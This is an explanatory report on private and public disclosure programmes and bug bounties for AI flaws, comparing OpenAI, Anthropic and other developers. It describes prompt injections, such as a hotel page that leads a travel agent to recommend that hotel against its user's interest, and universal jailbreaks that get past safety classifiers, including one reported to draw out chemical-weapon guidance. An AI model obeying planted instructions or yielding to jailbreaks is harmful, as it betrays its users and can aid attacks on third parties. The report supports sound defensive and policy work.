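# Private and public disclosure programmes for vulnerabilities in AI systems

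## How flaws in AI systems are reported, and what "private" and "public" mean

A vulnerability disclosure programme is a company's standing process for receiving reports of flaws in its products from people it does not employ. Software companies have run such programmes for decades, and developers of AI systems, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), have adopted them. A programme that pays for valid reports is called a bug bounty, while one that does not promise payment is simply called a disclosure programme.

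Both sorts come in "private" and "public" versions. In a private programme, the company picks its testers and usually has them sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal what they find without permission. A public programme takes reports from anyone. The labels combine two separate choices, who may take part and whether they may reveal what they find, and a fair amount of confusion in this area comes from treating these as one.

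### The kinds of flaw

"Flaw" is the broadest word in use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI problems and built a common one. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a policy, written or implicit, about the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw can exist without anyone intending harm and before any harm has happened. Once harm, loss or a violation has occurred in the real world, the paper calls it an incident.

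The definition applies only where there is a policy to violate. For example, getting Claude to recite its system prompt (the standing instructions its developer gives it) violates no policy, because Anthropic publishes those instructions itself and does not try to stop people from extracting them.

The most familiar flaw is an ordinary software bug in an AI product. For example, a coding error on a chatbot's website might show one customer the titles of another customer's conversations. The AI model doesn't cause this error, and a programmer can find and correct the faulty line.

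An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as browsing or sending email, as well as answering questions. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants where someone else's agent will read it, so that the agent acts against its user. For example, a traveller asks her agent for an honest comparison of hotels, but one hotel's web page contains a line telling AI agents to recommend that hotel, and her agent does so.

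A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, the measures developers use to stop it from giving prohibited help. The user is the attacker. Safeguards include training the model to refuse and adding safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. When OpenAI (2026) announced a public bounty for safety problems, it gave the mild example of a jailbreak that makes the model use rude language, and said it would not pay for one.

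Some jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that reliably draws out prohibited answers whatever the request. If a children's homework tutor is set to refuse swearing, film spoilers and finished essays, a universal jailbreak would unlock all three, whereas a narrow one might reveal only the ending of one film. Breadth is a matter of degree, and the draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 treats it as a score that can go up or down.

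### What software learned first

In the early days of commercial software, someone who found a security hole told the vendor privately and waited, though nothing obliged the vendor to answer. During the 1990s, researchers tired of waiting began to post complete details on open mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code. This practice, called full disclosure, made reports much harder to ignore, but it also gave attackers the details on the same day as everyone else.

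Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between private and public disclosure. The finder tells the vendor first, both keep the flaw secret for an embargo period while the vendor fixes it, and the finder then publishes. In many disputes, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), founded in 1988 at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, was also available as a go-between. It takes in reports, coordinates fixes among all the affected vendors and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, stress that no single vendor can keep a finding secret permanently under this system. They are not neutral, because both test AI models from outside the companies that develop them and want the same system for jailbreaks.

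Some researchers still practise full disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and they treat the case as a warning to vendors who threaten researchers or break their promises. They see a similar pattern among people who find jailbreaks, many of whom post them on X rather than sign an NDA.

Coordinated disclosure assumes that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from reading the same report. Anthropic describes this as the long-held view of the security community, and it has held up well enough for software that governments endorse it. But this view also assumes that defenders can fix the flaw, which is less certain with AI models.

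### Who may test, and what they may say afterwards

A company that sets up a programme has to decide who may enter it and what testers may say afterwards, and the two choices are independent. Bugcrowd, a firm that runs bounty programmes for other companies, makes coordinated disclosure the default for its clients' public programmes but lets a client choose non-disclosure instead. Its staff try to dissuade clients from non-disclosure but support those who still choose it. A programme can therefore be open to everyone and still forbid researchers from publishing their findings. For some of its other services, Bugcrowd's default is that nobody may publish a submission at any time.

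Programmes differ in who can take part. The most open ones provide a web form or email address that anyone can use, though the recipient normally wants a name. Longpre and colleagues found that only 3 of their 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Other programmes are open to anyone who registers. Under the May 2026 policy for its security bounty, Anthropic requires researchers to open their test accounts with an address issued by HackerOne, the platform that hosts the programme, and excludes people on sanctions lists. Application-only programmes also check a tester's identity, record and affiliation. For its bounty on biological risks, OpenAI (2026) asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign an NDA. The most restrictive programmes, such as the private bounty that Amazon launched in November 2025 for its Nova models, admit researchers only by invitation.

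Programmes also vary in how freely testers may publish. Some let testers publish whenever they like, some require an agreed delay, and others require the company's consent. The table below simplifies both scales. It counts a programme as "confidential" if testers can publish only if the company chooses to allow it.

| | Confidential | Publishable, usually after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed entry** | Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Government testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards (a loose fit) |
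| **Open entry** | No clear case today | Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak programme |

The top-left cell is the easiest to fill, and Anthropic's programme is one example. Members may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not reveal any jailbreak without express consent, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI's biology bounty would fit equally well, since the NDA in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

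Anthropic has opened a newer channel for reporting jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit without an NDA, may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. The channel does not pay for reports.

Closed testing with publishable results is rarer. The best candidate is the work of two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AISI had deep access to both companies' systems, including safeguard details that are not public. The companies afterwards published what they had learned, but this falls short of giving testers the right to publish. The *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) is another partial fit, because it was a contest rather than a standing channel for reports. Amazon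 selected and funded ten university teams to build either automated attack tools or safer coding assistants, and a public paper describes the competition.

The remaining combination is open entry with lasting secrecy. OpenAI's security bounty seemed to fit this description when it launched in 2023, as TechTarget reported that it forbade researchers to publish the vulnerabilities they submitted. OpenAI's terms on Bugcrowd are less strict. They require researchers to keep the details secret until the company authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days. This is close to coordinated disclosure, and to the terms of Anthropic's security bounty, which supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for written confirmation. Both companies therefore keep some control over publication.

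A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. Trying to extract harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use, so jailbreak researchers without this promise risk being sued or banned, which can deter them from taking part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the promise may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because many developers exclude them from their security programmes.

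### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

The software model applies directly to the first kind of flaw, the bug on the chatbot's website, but it fits jailbreaks and prompt injections less well, for four reasons.

A fix for a flaw in an AI system is often partial. OpenAI excludes model safety issues from its security bounty because, it says, they are not discrete bugs that someone can directly fix. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, it is harder to say exactly where a vulnerability lies in a machine-learning model than in ordinary software, because data shapes the model, whereas a programmer's logic shapes the software. With no faulty line of code to correct, a developer can retrain the model or make the classifier that screens requests stricter, but a stricter classifier also blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic knew this when it set Fable 5's classifier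 to block requests within a wide "safety margin" around the dangerous ones.

So far, safeguards have become harder, but not impossible, to bypass. Computer Weekly reported that AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Google has defended its lack of a jailbreak disclosure programme by saying that fixes need long-term effort across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims can be true, since a developer may well block one class quickly and still not know what the next one will look like.

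An attack on a language model may also work only some of the time, whereas most software bugs appear every time someone repeats the right steps. The model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can work once and fail the next time. OpenAI therefore accepts a prompt injection in its public safety bounty only if it works at least half the time. In an attack that CyberScoop described, researchers took over another user's AI agent at roughly that rate.

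Even an attack with a low success rate can be a threat, because attackers can try again. If an attack works one time in twenty and each attempt is independent, someone who tries fifty times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The same arithmetic makes a fix hard to confirm. If a developer runs a reported jailbreak 100 times after the fix and it fails every time, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it now works less than about 3% of the time.

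One technique may work on many developers' models, which raises the question of whose flaw it is. Longpre and colleagues call these "universal flaws", a slightly confusing term because a universal *jailbreak* is one that works across many requests and may affect only one company's model. Software can also have flaws that affect many companies. The Log4Shell vulnerability of 2021 was in a logging component that many products shared, but the component's maintainers could issue a patch for everyone to install. When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, there is no shared part to patch, so each developer has to work out its own defence. *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter on disclosure policy, therefore classes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than a single vendor's bugs (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). For now, the person who finds the flaw does most of the coordinating. Researchers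 repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that involved several developers, and the answer was often to fill in several different forms.

Finally, the evidence of a flaw may itself be dangerous. Researchers show that a software vulnerability is real by supplying code that exploits it, and that code becomes much less dangerous once customers have installed the patch. The obvious evidence that a jailbreak defeats the safeguards on biological weapons is the model's answer, which, if accurate, stays just as dangerous after the developer has fixed the jailbreak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and by Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account received only an automated reply. The law can punish possessing or transmitting sexual images of children whatever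 the motive, so a well-meaning reporter could commit an offence by attaching the evidence. Only one of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues examined offered guidance on this.

### The question the UK agencies asked

On 2 September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) discussed the comparison with software in a joint blog post, *From bugs to bypasses*. Kate S, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, and Robert Kirk, a research scientist at AISI, wrote the post. They broadly welcomed the bounties OpenAI and Anthropic had launched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They thought such programmes could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage a habit of responsible reporting.

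Kirk and his co-author based their advice partly on AISI's experience of judging a public contest in attacking AI agents. They said a developer should define the scope clearly, look for weaknesses itself and deal with those before inviting outsiders in, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. It should also have its ordinary security in order first, because otherwise, as Rowe reports their advice in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, it might mishandle the reports it receives. The two also warned that triage, which means sorting reports by validity, novelty and severity, takes a lot of work, and that having a programme does not in itself make a model safer.

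The paper calls for further research on how public and open such programmes should be. This is one of several questions it raises that follow from the differences between AI flaws and software bugs. Others include how to handle an attack that carries over to other models, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use. Developers have already adopted different policies. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and runs private campaigns for particular kinds of harm, while Anthropic covers biological jailbreaks with an NDA and lets anyone report cyber jailbreaks.

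## Deciding which flaws go to which programme

A developer that runs more than one programme has to tell outsiders which flaws belong in each. OpenAI and Anthropic now run three each, some open to anyone and others only to selected testers. Both companies built up their sets over time, adding programmes for flaws that the existing ones did not cover.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic accept

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 for ordinary software flaws in its services. It raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. In November 2026 it added bonuses for high-quality reports and for returning researchers. A single finding can now earn up to $172,000, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

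Few findings will earn close to that. The base reward for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT is normally at most $30,000, though exceptional findings can reach $100,000 before bonuses. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI used the maximum to illustrate how the bonuses add up and had not paid it to anyone. In another OpenAI example, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would earn about $51,600, up from $6,500.

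OpenAI's safety bounty, open since March 2026, takes flaws that do not count as security bugs but could still hurt someone. Much of its scope concerns agents, including prompt injections that make a customer's browsing agent leak private information. It also covers flaws that expose OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account bans. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, gives the top reward as $7,500. Staff of the two open bounties, safety and security, sort the reports and may move them between the two.

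OpenAI handles jailbreaks related to biological weapons in a closed programme, which it first ran as a series of one-off campaigns. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten of the company's test questions with a single prompt. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. In July 2026 OpenAI made the programme permanent, began taking applications year-round and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

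Anthropic announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. Its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions an earlier invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) was not quite right to say that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. The top reward was $15,000 in 2024, rose to $25,000 in May 2025 and is now $35,000. Over the same period, the scope narrowed from cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon to biological threats.

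Anthropic opened its security bounty to everyone in May 2026 and closed an older, unpaid programme for security reports. It added the unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks in July. The table gives the latest terms the two companies had published by late 2026.

| Company | Programme | Flaws accepted | Who may enter | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security bounty (2023) | Software flaws in ChatGPT, Codex and other services | Anyone | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses |
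| OpenAI | Safety bounty (March 2026) | Hijacked or misbehaving agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Anyone | $7,500 |
| OpenAI | Bio Bounty (permanent since July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 |
| Anthropic | Model Safety Bug Bounty (2024) | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Accepted applicants | $35,000 |
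| Anthropic | Security bounty (open to all since May 2026) | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Anyone not under sanctions | No maximum in the policy |
| Anthropic | Cyber Jailbreak programme (July 2026) | Jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks | Anyone | Unpaid |

### What the other large developers accept

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have been less willing to accept reports of jailbreaks. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers on safety, compared seven companies and found that only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Google's programme for abuse of its AI products covered model theft and training data extraction, among other things, but not jailbreaks. Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security problems.

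The comparison predates OpenAI's biology campaign for GPT-5, but the other companies seem to have changed little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks. SpaceXAI's bounty rules refer people who find problems with its models to an email address.

Microsoft revised its rules for AI flaws more often than any other company examined in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), and it publishes a separate severity table for those flaws. Amazon runs an invitation-only bounty for its Nova models. Its published policy treats some bad outputs as questions of responsible use because they have "no clear application security impact".

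As a rough rule, discrete bugs that a programmer can fix go to an open programme, and jailbreaks that unlock dangerous knowledge go to a closed one if the company has one. Other jailbreaks often go to neither. At OpenAI, a way to read a stranger's ChatGPT conversations goes to the security bounty, and a way to get detailed answers about biological weapons goes to the biology bounty, which requires an application. But both open bounties exclude ways to get ChatGPT to write malicious code, and the permanent closed bounty does not cover them.

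That gap matters more as models improve. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, but researchers can't plan around them because one may not be running.

### How 264 vendors treat AI flaws

Piao and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, looked at the same question across a much larger group of companies. They took their sample from the product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes for nine categories of AI product, which helped them leave out firms that use "AI" mainly as a slogan. For each of the 264 vendors, they searched the bounty platforms, the web and the standard file where websites list security contacts, and they found 168 policies in total. Two of the researchers then classified the same 100 passages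 separately to check that they were reading the policies the same way. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

The study found no disclosure channel of any kind for 96 vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that build the underlying models, only 8% had no channel and about half addressed AI. Ten vendors ran private programmes whose scope outsiders could not see, so a study of public policies may miss some of what private programmes cover.

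Some of the other 82% accept reports about AI under general rules written for ordinary software. For example, the policy of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did not mention AI flaws, but the company had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. The researchers argue that a finder can't know in advance whether a company will accept such a report.

Policies that listed particular flaws mostly followed the sorting rule. All nine that mentioned improper access to data accepted reports of it. Ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection accepted it, but only 3 of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them. The paper reports the jailbreak figure as 27%, which suggests more precision than 11 policies can support. The data end in August 2025, before OpenAI's safety bounty and Anthropic's cyber channel existed.

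To check whether companies were inviting reports of the right problems, the team also compared the policies with papers from four leading security conferences and with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of 1,130 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. About 320 of the incidents involved vendors in the sample. Of these, 26% concerned discrimination or toxic content and 15% misinformation, but few policies covered these problems. The policies were closer to academic research, which also concentrates on technical attacks, but lagged years behind it. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copies a model by querying it, but no policy invited reports of such attacks until Google's and Microsoft's did in 2023.

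The delay is fairly well documented, but the mismatch with incidents is harder to interpret because the database relies heavily on press reports, which over-represent misinformation and miss security flaws that companies fix quietly. A bounty may also be poorly suited to a chatbot's everyday errors. If a model regularly gets historical dates wrong, paying strangers for each example would be expensive, and the developer would learn little new.

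### Why developers exclude jailbreaks

OpenAI's reason is that jailbreaks are not discrete, fixable bugs. It gave the same reason in 2023, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The company applies a similar test in its safety bounty, where it may pay for a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

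Other companies seldom exclude flaws on the grounds that they cannot be patched. Piao and colleagues counted the explanations that vendors gave for excluding AI flaws of all kinds, and found lack of demonstrable impact eight times, expected behaviour seven times and the impossibility of a patch twice. Google told researchers that fully mitigating jailbreaks might be infeasible, but also that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session". A comparison from Piao and colleagues helps to explain this view. A spell-checker will correct the spelling in an abusive letter, and nobody would report that as a bug.

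The argument from fixability would also exclude prompt injections, which exploit the model's behaviour too, yet OpenAI pays for them. A better explanation is that a prompt injection harms one of the company's own customers, such as a traveller whose agent recommends the wrong hotel, whereas a jailbreaker gets only what they asked for. That distinction makes sense for rude language, but much less sense for weapons or cyberattacks, where the victims are people outside the conversation.

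OpenAI's rewards also suggest that a jailbreak can be worth reporting even if it has no straightforward fix. The company offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak on biology, more than the usual maximum of $30,000, before bonuses, for a critical software flaw in ChatGPT.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who dispute that jailbreaks are slow to fix, also suspect that companies are protecting themselves from lawsuits when they don't acknowledge reports of dangerous flaws. A company's record of a flaw may become evidence if someone later sues it for negligence. The two also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. The testimony is good evidence that developers worry about being sued, but not that any of them has ignored a jailbreak report for that reason.

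Volume is a more practical difficulty. Almost anyone can get a chatbot to say something it shouldn't, and Piao and colleagues describe vendors struggling to encourage useful AI reports without attracting many that have no bearing on security. The biology bounties deal with this by setting a fixed test. Anthropic gives accepted testers a set of harmful questions and pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers are, while OpenAI's 2025 campaign used ten questions. Reports that make no progress on the test are easy to reject. Developers could write similar tests for other serious harms, which would let them accept important jailbreaks without also accepting every one that only produces rude text.

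### Why Anthropic treats biology and hacking differently

Anthropic keeps its biology bounty confidential but lets people eventually publish cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the difference comes from outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. Anthropic set up the cyber channel shortly after the US government cut off access to Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, when the company had a strong reason to show it could handle such reports.

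The timing supports them. Quartz (2026) reported the plan for the channel as part of Anthropic's response to the episode, and Anthropic said the events showed that the industry needed a consistent way to assess and fix jailbreaks. The channel's scope also fits, since it covers the model that the government had acted against. Some older evidence supports them too. In 2024 Anthropic put cyberattacks and weapons in the same invitation-only bounty, so it evidently did not think then that hacking called for a more open approach.

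The government's action can't explain all of Anthropic's interest in hearing from outsiders. Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned to expand its jailbreak bounty, and in May 2025 it started taking public reports of some biological jailbreaks, though there was no comparable crisis at the time. It also ran an external bounty on Fable 5 before the model's launch (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Far more people have a protective use for detailed information about cyberattacks than about biological weapons. Much of cybersecurity is "dual use", because defenders look for the same weaknesses in their own systems that attackers would exploit. Anthropic therefore sorts cyber requests into four categories, and aims to block the most harmful, such as writing ransomware, and allow the most benign, such as fixing a known bug.

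Knowledge about hacking can also go out of date and become harmless in a way that accurate instructions for a biological weapon don't. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find the Log4Shell vulnerability. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, when no other tool could have found the vulnerability, but today it would get the lowest severity rating because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

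But the dual-use argument only partly justifies the open channel. It is a strong reason to let Fable 5 look for bugs, but a weaker reason to let people publish ways around its safeguards. Anthropic uses the argument to explain what its classifiers block, not who may report or publish a jailbreak. A cyber jailbreak can unlock ransomware as well as bug-hunting, and Anthropic scores a jailbreak higher on its own scale once attackers can easily obtain it.

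Government pressure most likely determined when Anthropic opened the channel and which model it covered, while the difference in risk made it easier to start with hacking than with biology. A similar channel for another kind of harm, opened without government pressure, would be evidence against the pressure theory. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have called for such a channel.

### Where an unvetted finder can report a weapons-related jailbreak

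Someone with no record in the field might find a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a person outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to disclose this safely to the developer. If they mean that no route exists, they are wrong about Anthropic. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form for submitting universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats, and the sender does not have to join the bounty first. When Anthropic (2025) first invited such reports, it asked for jailbreaks that people had seen on social media and other public platforms, but the current page drops that restriction.

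The form doesn't mention chemical or nuclear weapons, but a finder can email any jailbreak to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives one address for jailbreaks and the rules Anthropic published for its security bounty in May 2026 give another, so it isn't obvious which one to use.

The terms of OpenAI's security bounty also direct people with jailbreaks to a feedback form, and OpenAI promised in those terms not to pursue researchers who study model issues within its rules. Anthropic's position is less clear. Its 2025 policy welcomes jailbreak reports but excludes adversarial testing of its models, so someone who has jailbroken Claude might reasonably wonder whether the promise of legal protection applies to them.

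The critics therefore have a stronger case if they emphasise "safely". Anthropic's reporting page offers no payment and gives no deadline for a reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to personally contact people on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings, and most finders don't know anyone to contact. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release, so he is better connected than almost any independent researcher.

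The reporting routes at other companies are worse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product tools and found a thumbs-down button, which gave no acknowledgement, and a form for legal complaints, which came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe how a jailbreak worked. Barton-Cooper also sent a report to the address given in SpaceXAI's own rules and received only an automated reply in October 2025.

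SpaceXAI may treat other reports differently from the one email that went unanswered, and publishing an address doesn't prove that anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI reads what arrives there. Piao and colleagues found eight vendors that keep AI flaws out of their main programme but offer a separate form or address, always without a reward. They recommend research into which department receives these reports. To know where to send a report, a finder has to work out whether the flaw counts as a security bug, a safety problem or a jailbreak, and if it's a jailbreak, which kind. A developer could instead accept everything through one form and sort the reports itself, much as OpenAI already moves reports between its two open bounties.

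## Choosing who may test

A developer that runs a closed programme decides whom to admit by vetting applicants, which means checking their identity, record and affiliation. The biology bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest examples of how AI developers do this, and the checks the two companies describe publicly are fairly light.

### What each step screens out

Vetting usually begins with an application. OpenAI and Anthropic both review applications as they arrive. According to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), applicants fill in a short form and must already have a ChatGPT account. These requirements screen out spam and casual applicants, but few people who seriously want to take part. A deadline screens out more people. When Anthropic first took applications to test for universal jailbreaks, in 2024, the form closed on 16 August and successful applicants did not hear back until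 the autumn.

Applicants mainly need to show evidence of past work. In 2024, Anthropic asked for experienced AI security researchers or people with "demonstrated expertise" in finding jailbreaks, and OpenAI asked applicants to its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) for a brief track record. This requirement screens out people who would probably waste the staff's time, but also talented people who have never done such work. Neither company said in its announcement how much experience is enough.

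OpenAI also asks applicants for their affiliation. An employer or university can confirm that an applicant is real, and OpenAI can complain to it if the tester breaks the rules. Independent researchers have no such backing, though OpenAI doesn't say whether this counts against them.

An identity check would catch someone using another person's record, and a sanctions check would catch someone the company may not legally pay. Neither company mentions these checks when describing its biology bounty, though both may well make them before signing a contract or paying a reward. As in its security bounty, Anthropic requires testers to use a HackerOne address. This ties the testing to a known participant but does not prove that person's legal name. Some bounty platforms go further and offer companies a pool of hackers with verified identities (Walshe and Simpson, 2022, *Coordinated Vulnerability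 Disclosure programme effectiveness*).

Companies invite some testers directly, so they don't have to compete for a place. For its GPT-5.5 bounty, OpenAI invited "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and also reviewed new applications. Anthropic started its May 2025 round with people who had taken part the year before, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). An invitation list excludes anyone the company doesn't know. OpenAI reduced this effect slightly by keeping unsuccessful applications on file for later groups of testers. Some accepted testers drop out rather than sign the NDA.

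Once accepted, testers receive access that the public doesn't have. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic let them attack safeguards it had not yet released. Its current bounty gives them free use of a test model with the same classifiers as its most advanced public model. Anthropic allows them to use the test model only for authorised testing, so this step restricts how people use their access more than who may test.

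### The case for vetting

The most obvious reason to vet testers is to limit how many people see the model's dangerous answers and the list of test questions, which is itself sensitive. This offers limited protection if the model is already on sale, because anyone with an account can try to jailbreak it whether or not a bounty exists. An open bounty would also give them the test questions and the incentive of a $35,000 reward.

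Vetting matters more when testers get access that the public can't. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, runs both public and private contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company's public Arena offers only models with their safeguards in place. Its private arenas sometimes offer models without safeguards to vetted testers who have signed NDAs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that deeper access makes outside testing more rigorous and reduces false negatives, meaning dangers that testers miss. The paper considers leaks of company secrets unlikely but possible, and warns that supporting outside testers could strain a developer's staff.

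Anthropic said in both 2024 and 2025 that it was keeping its bounty invitation-only so that it could give timely feedback on submissions. Experience with ordinary software makes it plausible that staff time is the constraint. Walshe and Simpson collected 39 survey responses from people who run disclosure programmes and interviewed eight, and found that large numbers of poor reports still used up the programmes' resources. They also cite Al-Banna and colleagues, who found that a private programme can select for expertise, while a public one cannot keep out unskilled participants.

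In 2024, Anthropic planned to widen entry later, but in March 2026 testers still had to apply. The workload may have stayed too high, but the strict NDA suggests that secrecy had become a separate reason to restrict entry.

Vetting also makes approved testing easier to tell from real misuse. A tester trying to extract weapons instructions types much the same things as a criminal, so a company that doesn't know who is testing may ban a tester or dismiss a real attack as a test. Anthropic uses its bounty to check whether its monitoring detects jailbreaks, which is easier if it knows which accounts are attacking. Registration without vetting would achieve some of this, since an open programme can issue accounts marked as belonging to testers. But a criminal could register for one too, so the company would have to decide how much to trust the mark.

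### The case against vetting

Choosing people by their record excludes those who don't have one yet. The best performer on Gray Swan's original Arena, which was open to anyone, was a Melbourne lawyer who happened to be good at tricking models. A programme that asked applicants for experience in AI security might well have turned the lawyer away. It is also hard to build a record outside a programme without risking a ban.

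This argument may be getting weaker as the work becomes more technical. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking today's AI agents takes much more expertise than fooling a chatbot did in 2024, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. He still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. His company depends on such people, so he has some reason to be encouraging.

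A more serious problem is that testers come to resemble one another. If a company invites last year's participants and recruits newcomers with similar records, it will get people who know similar tricks and overlook similar flaws. Outsiders can't easily check whether this has happened at Anthropic, because its NDA forbids testers from identifying one another.

The developer is also choosing its own critics. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compare this to the conflict of interest when a firm selects its own auditor. They report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its access programmes, and that applicants without connections might never hear back. This evidence is informal, drawn from conversations among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that it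 leaves out people who were deterred from such research. They also suggest that the companies may simply have had a backlog of applications and few staff to deal with it.

Selection can also favour wealthy countries, though the best evidence comes from testing by governments rather than from bounties. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) traces who did what in three joint exercises by an international network of ten government AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring guides. The automated graders disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan team was well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but had no control over the grading tools.

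Money can't be the whole explanation, because there is no record of Canada running a model in any of the exercises either. The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a bigger role.

### Academic access schemes

Developers also give selected academics free or cheap use of their models through schemes such as OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. These schemes support research in general, not just the search for flaws, but a developer might point to them in response to people who want to test its models without joining a bounty.

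*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compared the public terms of ten schemes, six of them run by AI developers, as of 19 September 2026. Nine stated who was eligible, and five accepted only certain types of institution, which rules out many independent testers. The terms were much vaguer about what happened after an award. Six did not state how long access would last. Eight or nine (two AI-assisted readings of the documents disagreed) left it unclear whether researchers could start the intended work without further permission from their own institution.

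Permission for students to use awarded accounts can be slow to arrive. Lavinda had been awarded 25 accounts and, as university policy required, asked whether supervised students could use them. Eighteen days later, the only response was an automated ticket. We can't judge from one case how common such delays are, but a developer would have counted this award as access granted.

Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that schemes like these cannot replace independent testing because they represent too little of the research community and provide too little funding, and because companies control them and may favour researchers who share their outlook. Someone whose application goes unanswered must either keep waiting or test without permission and risk losing their account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during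 public-interest research.

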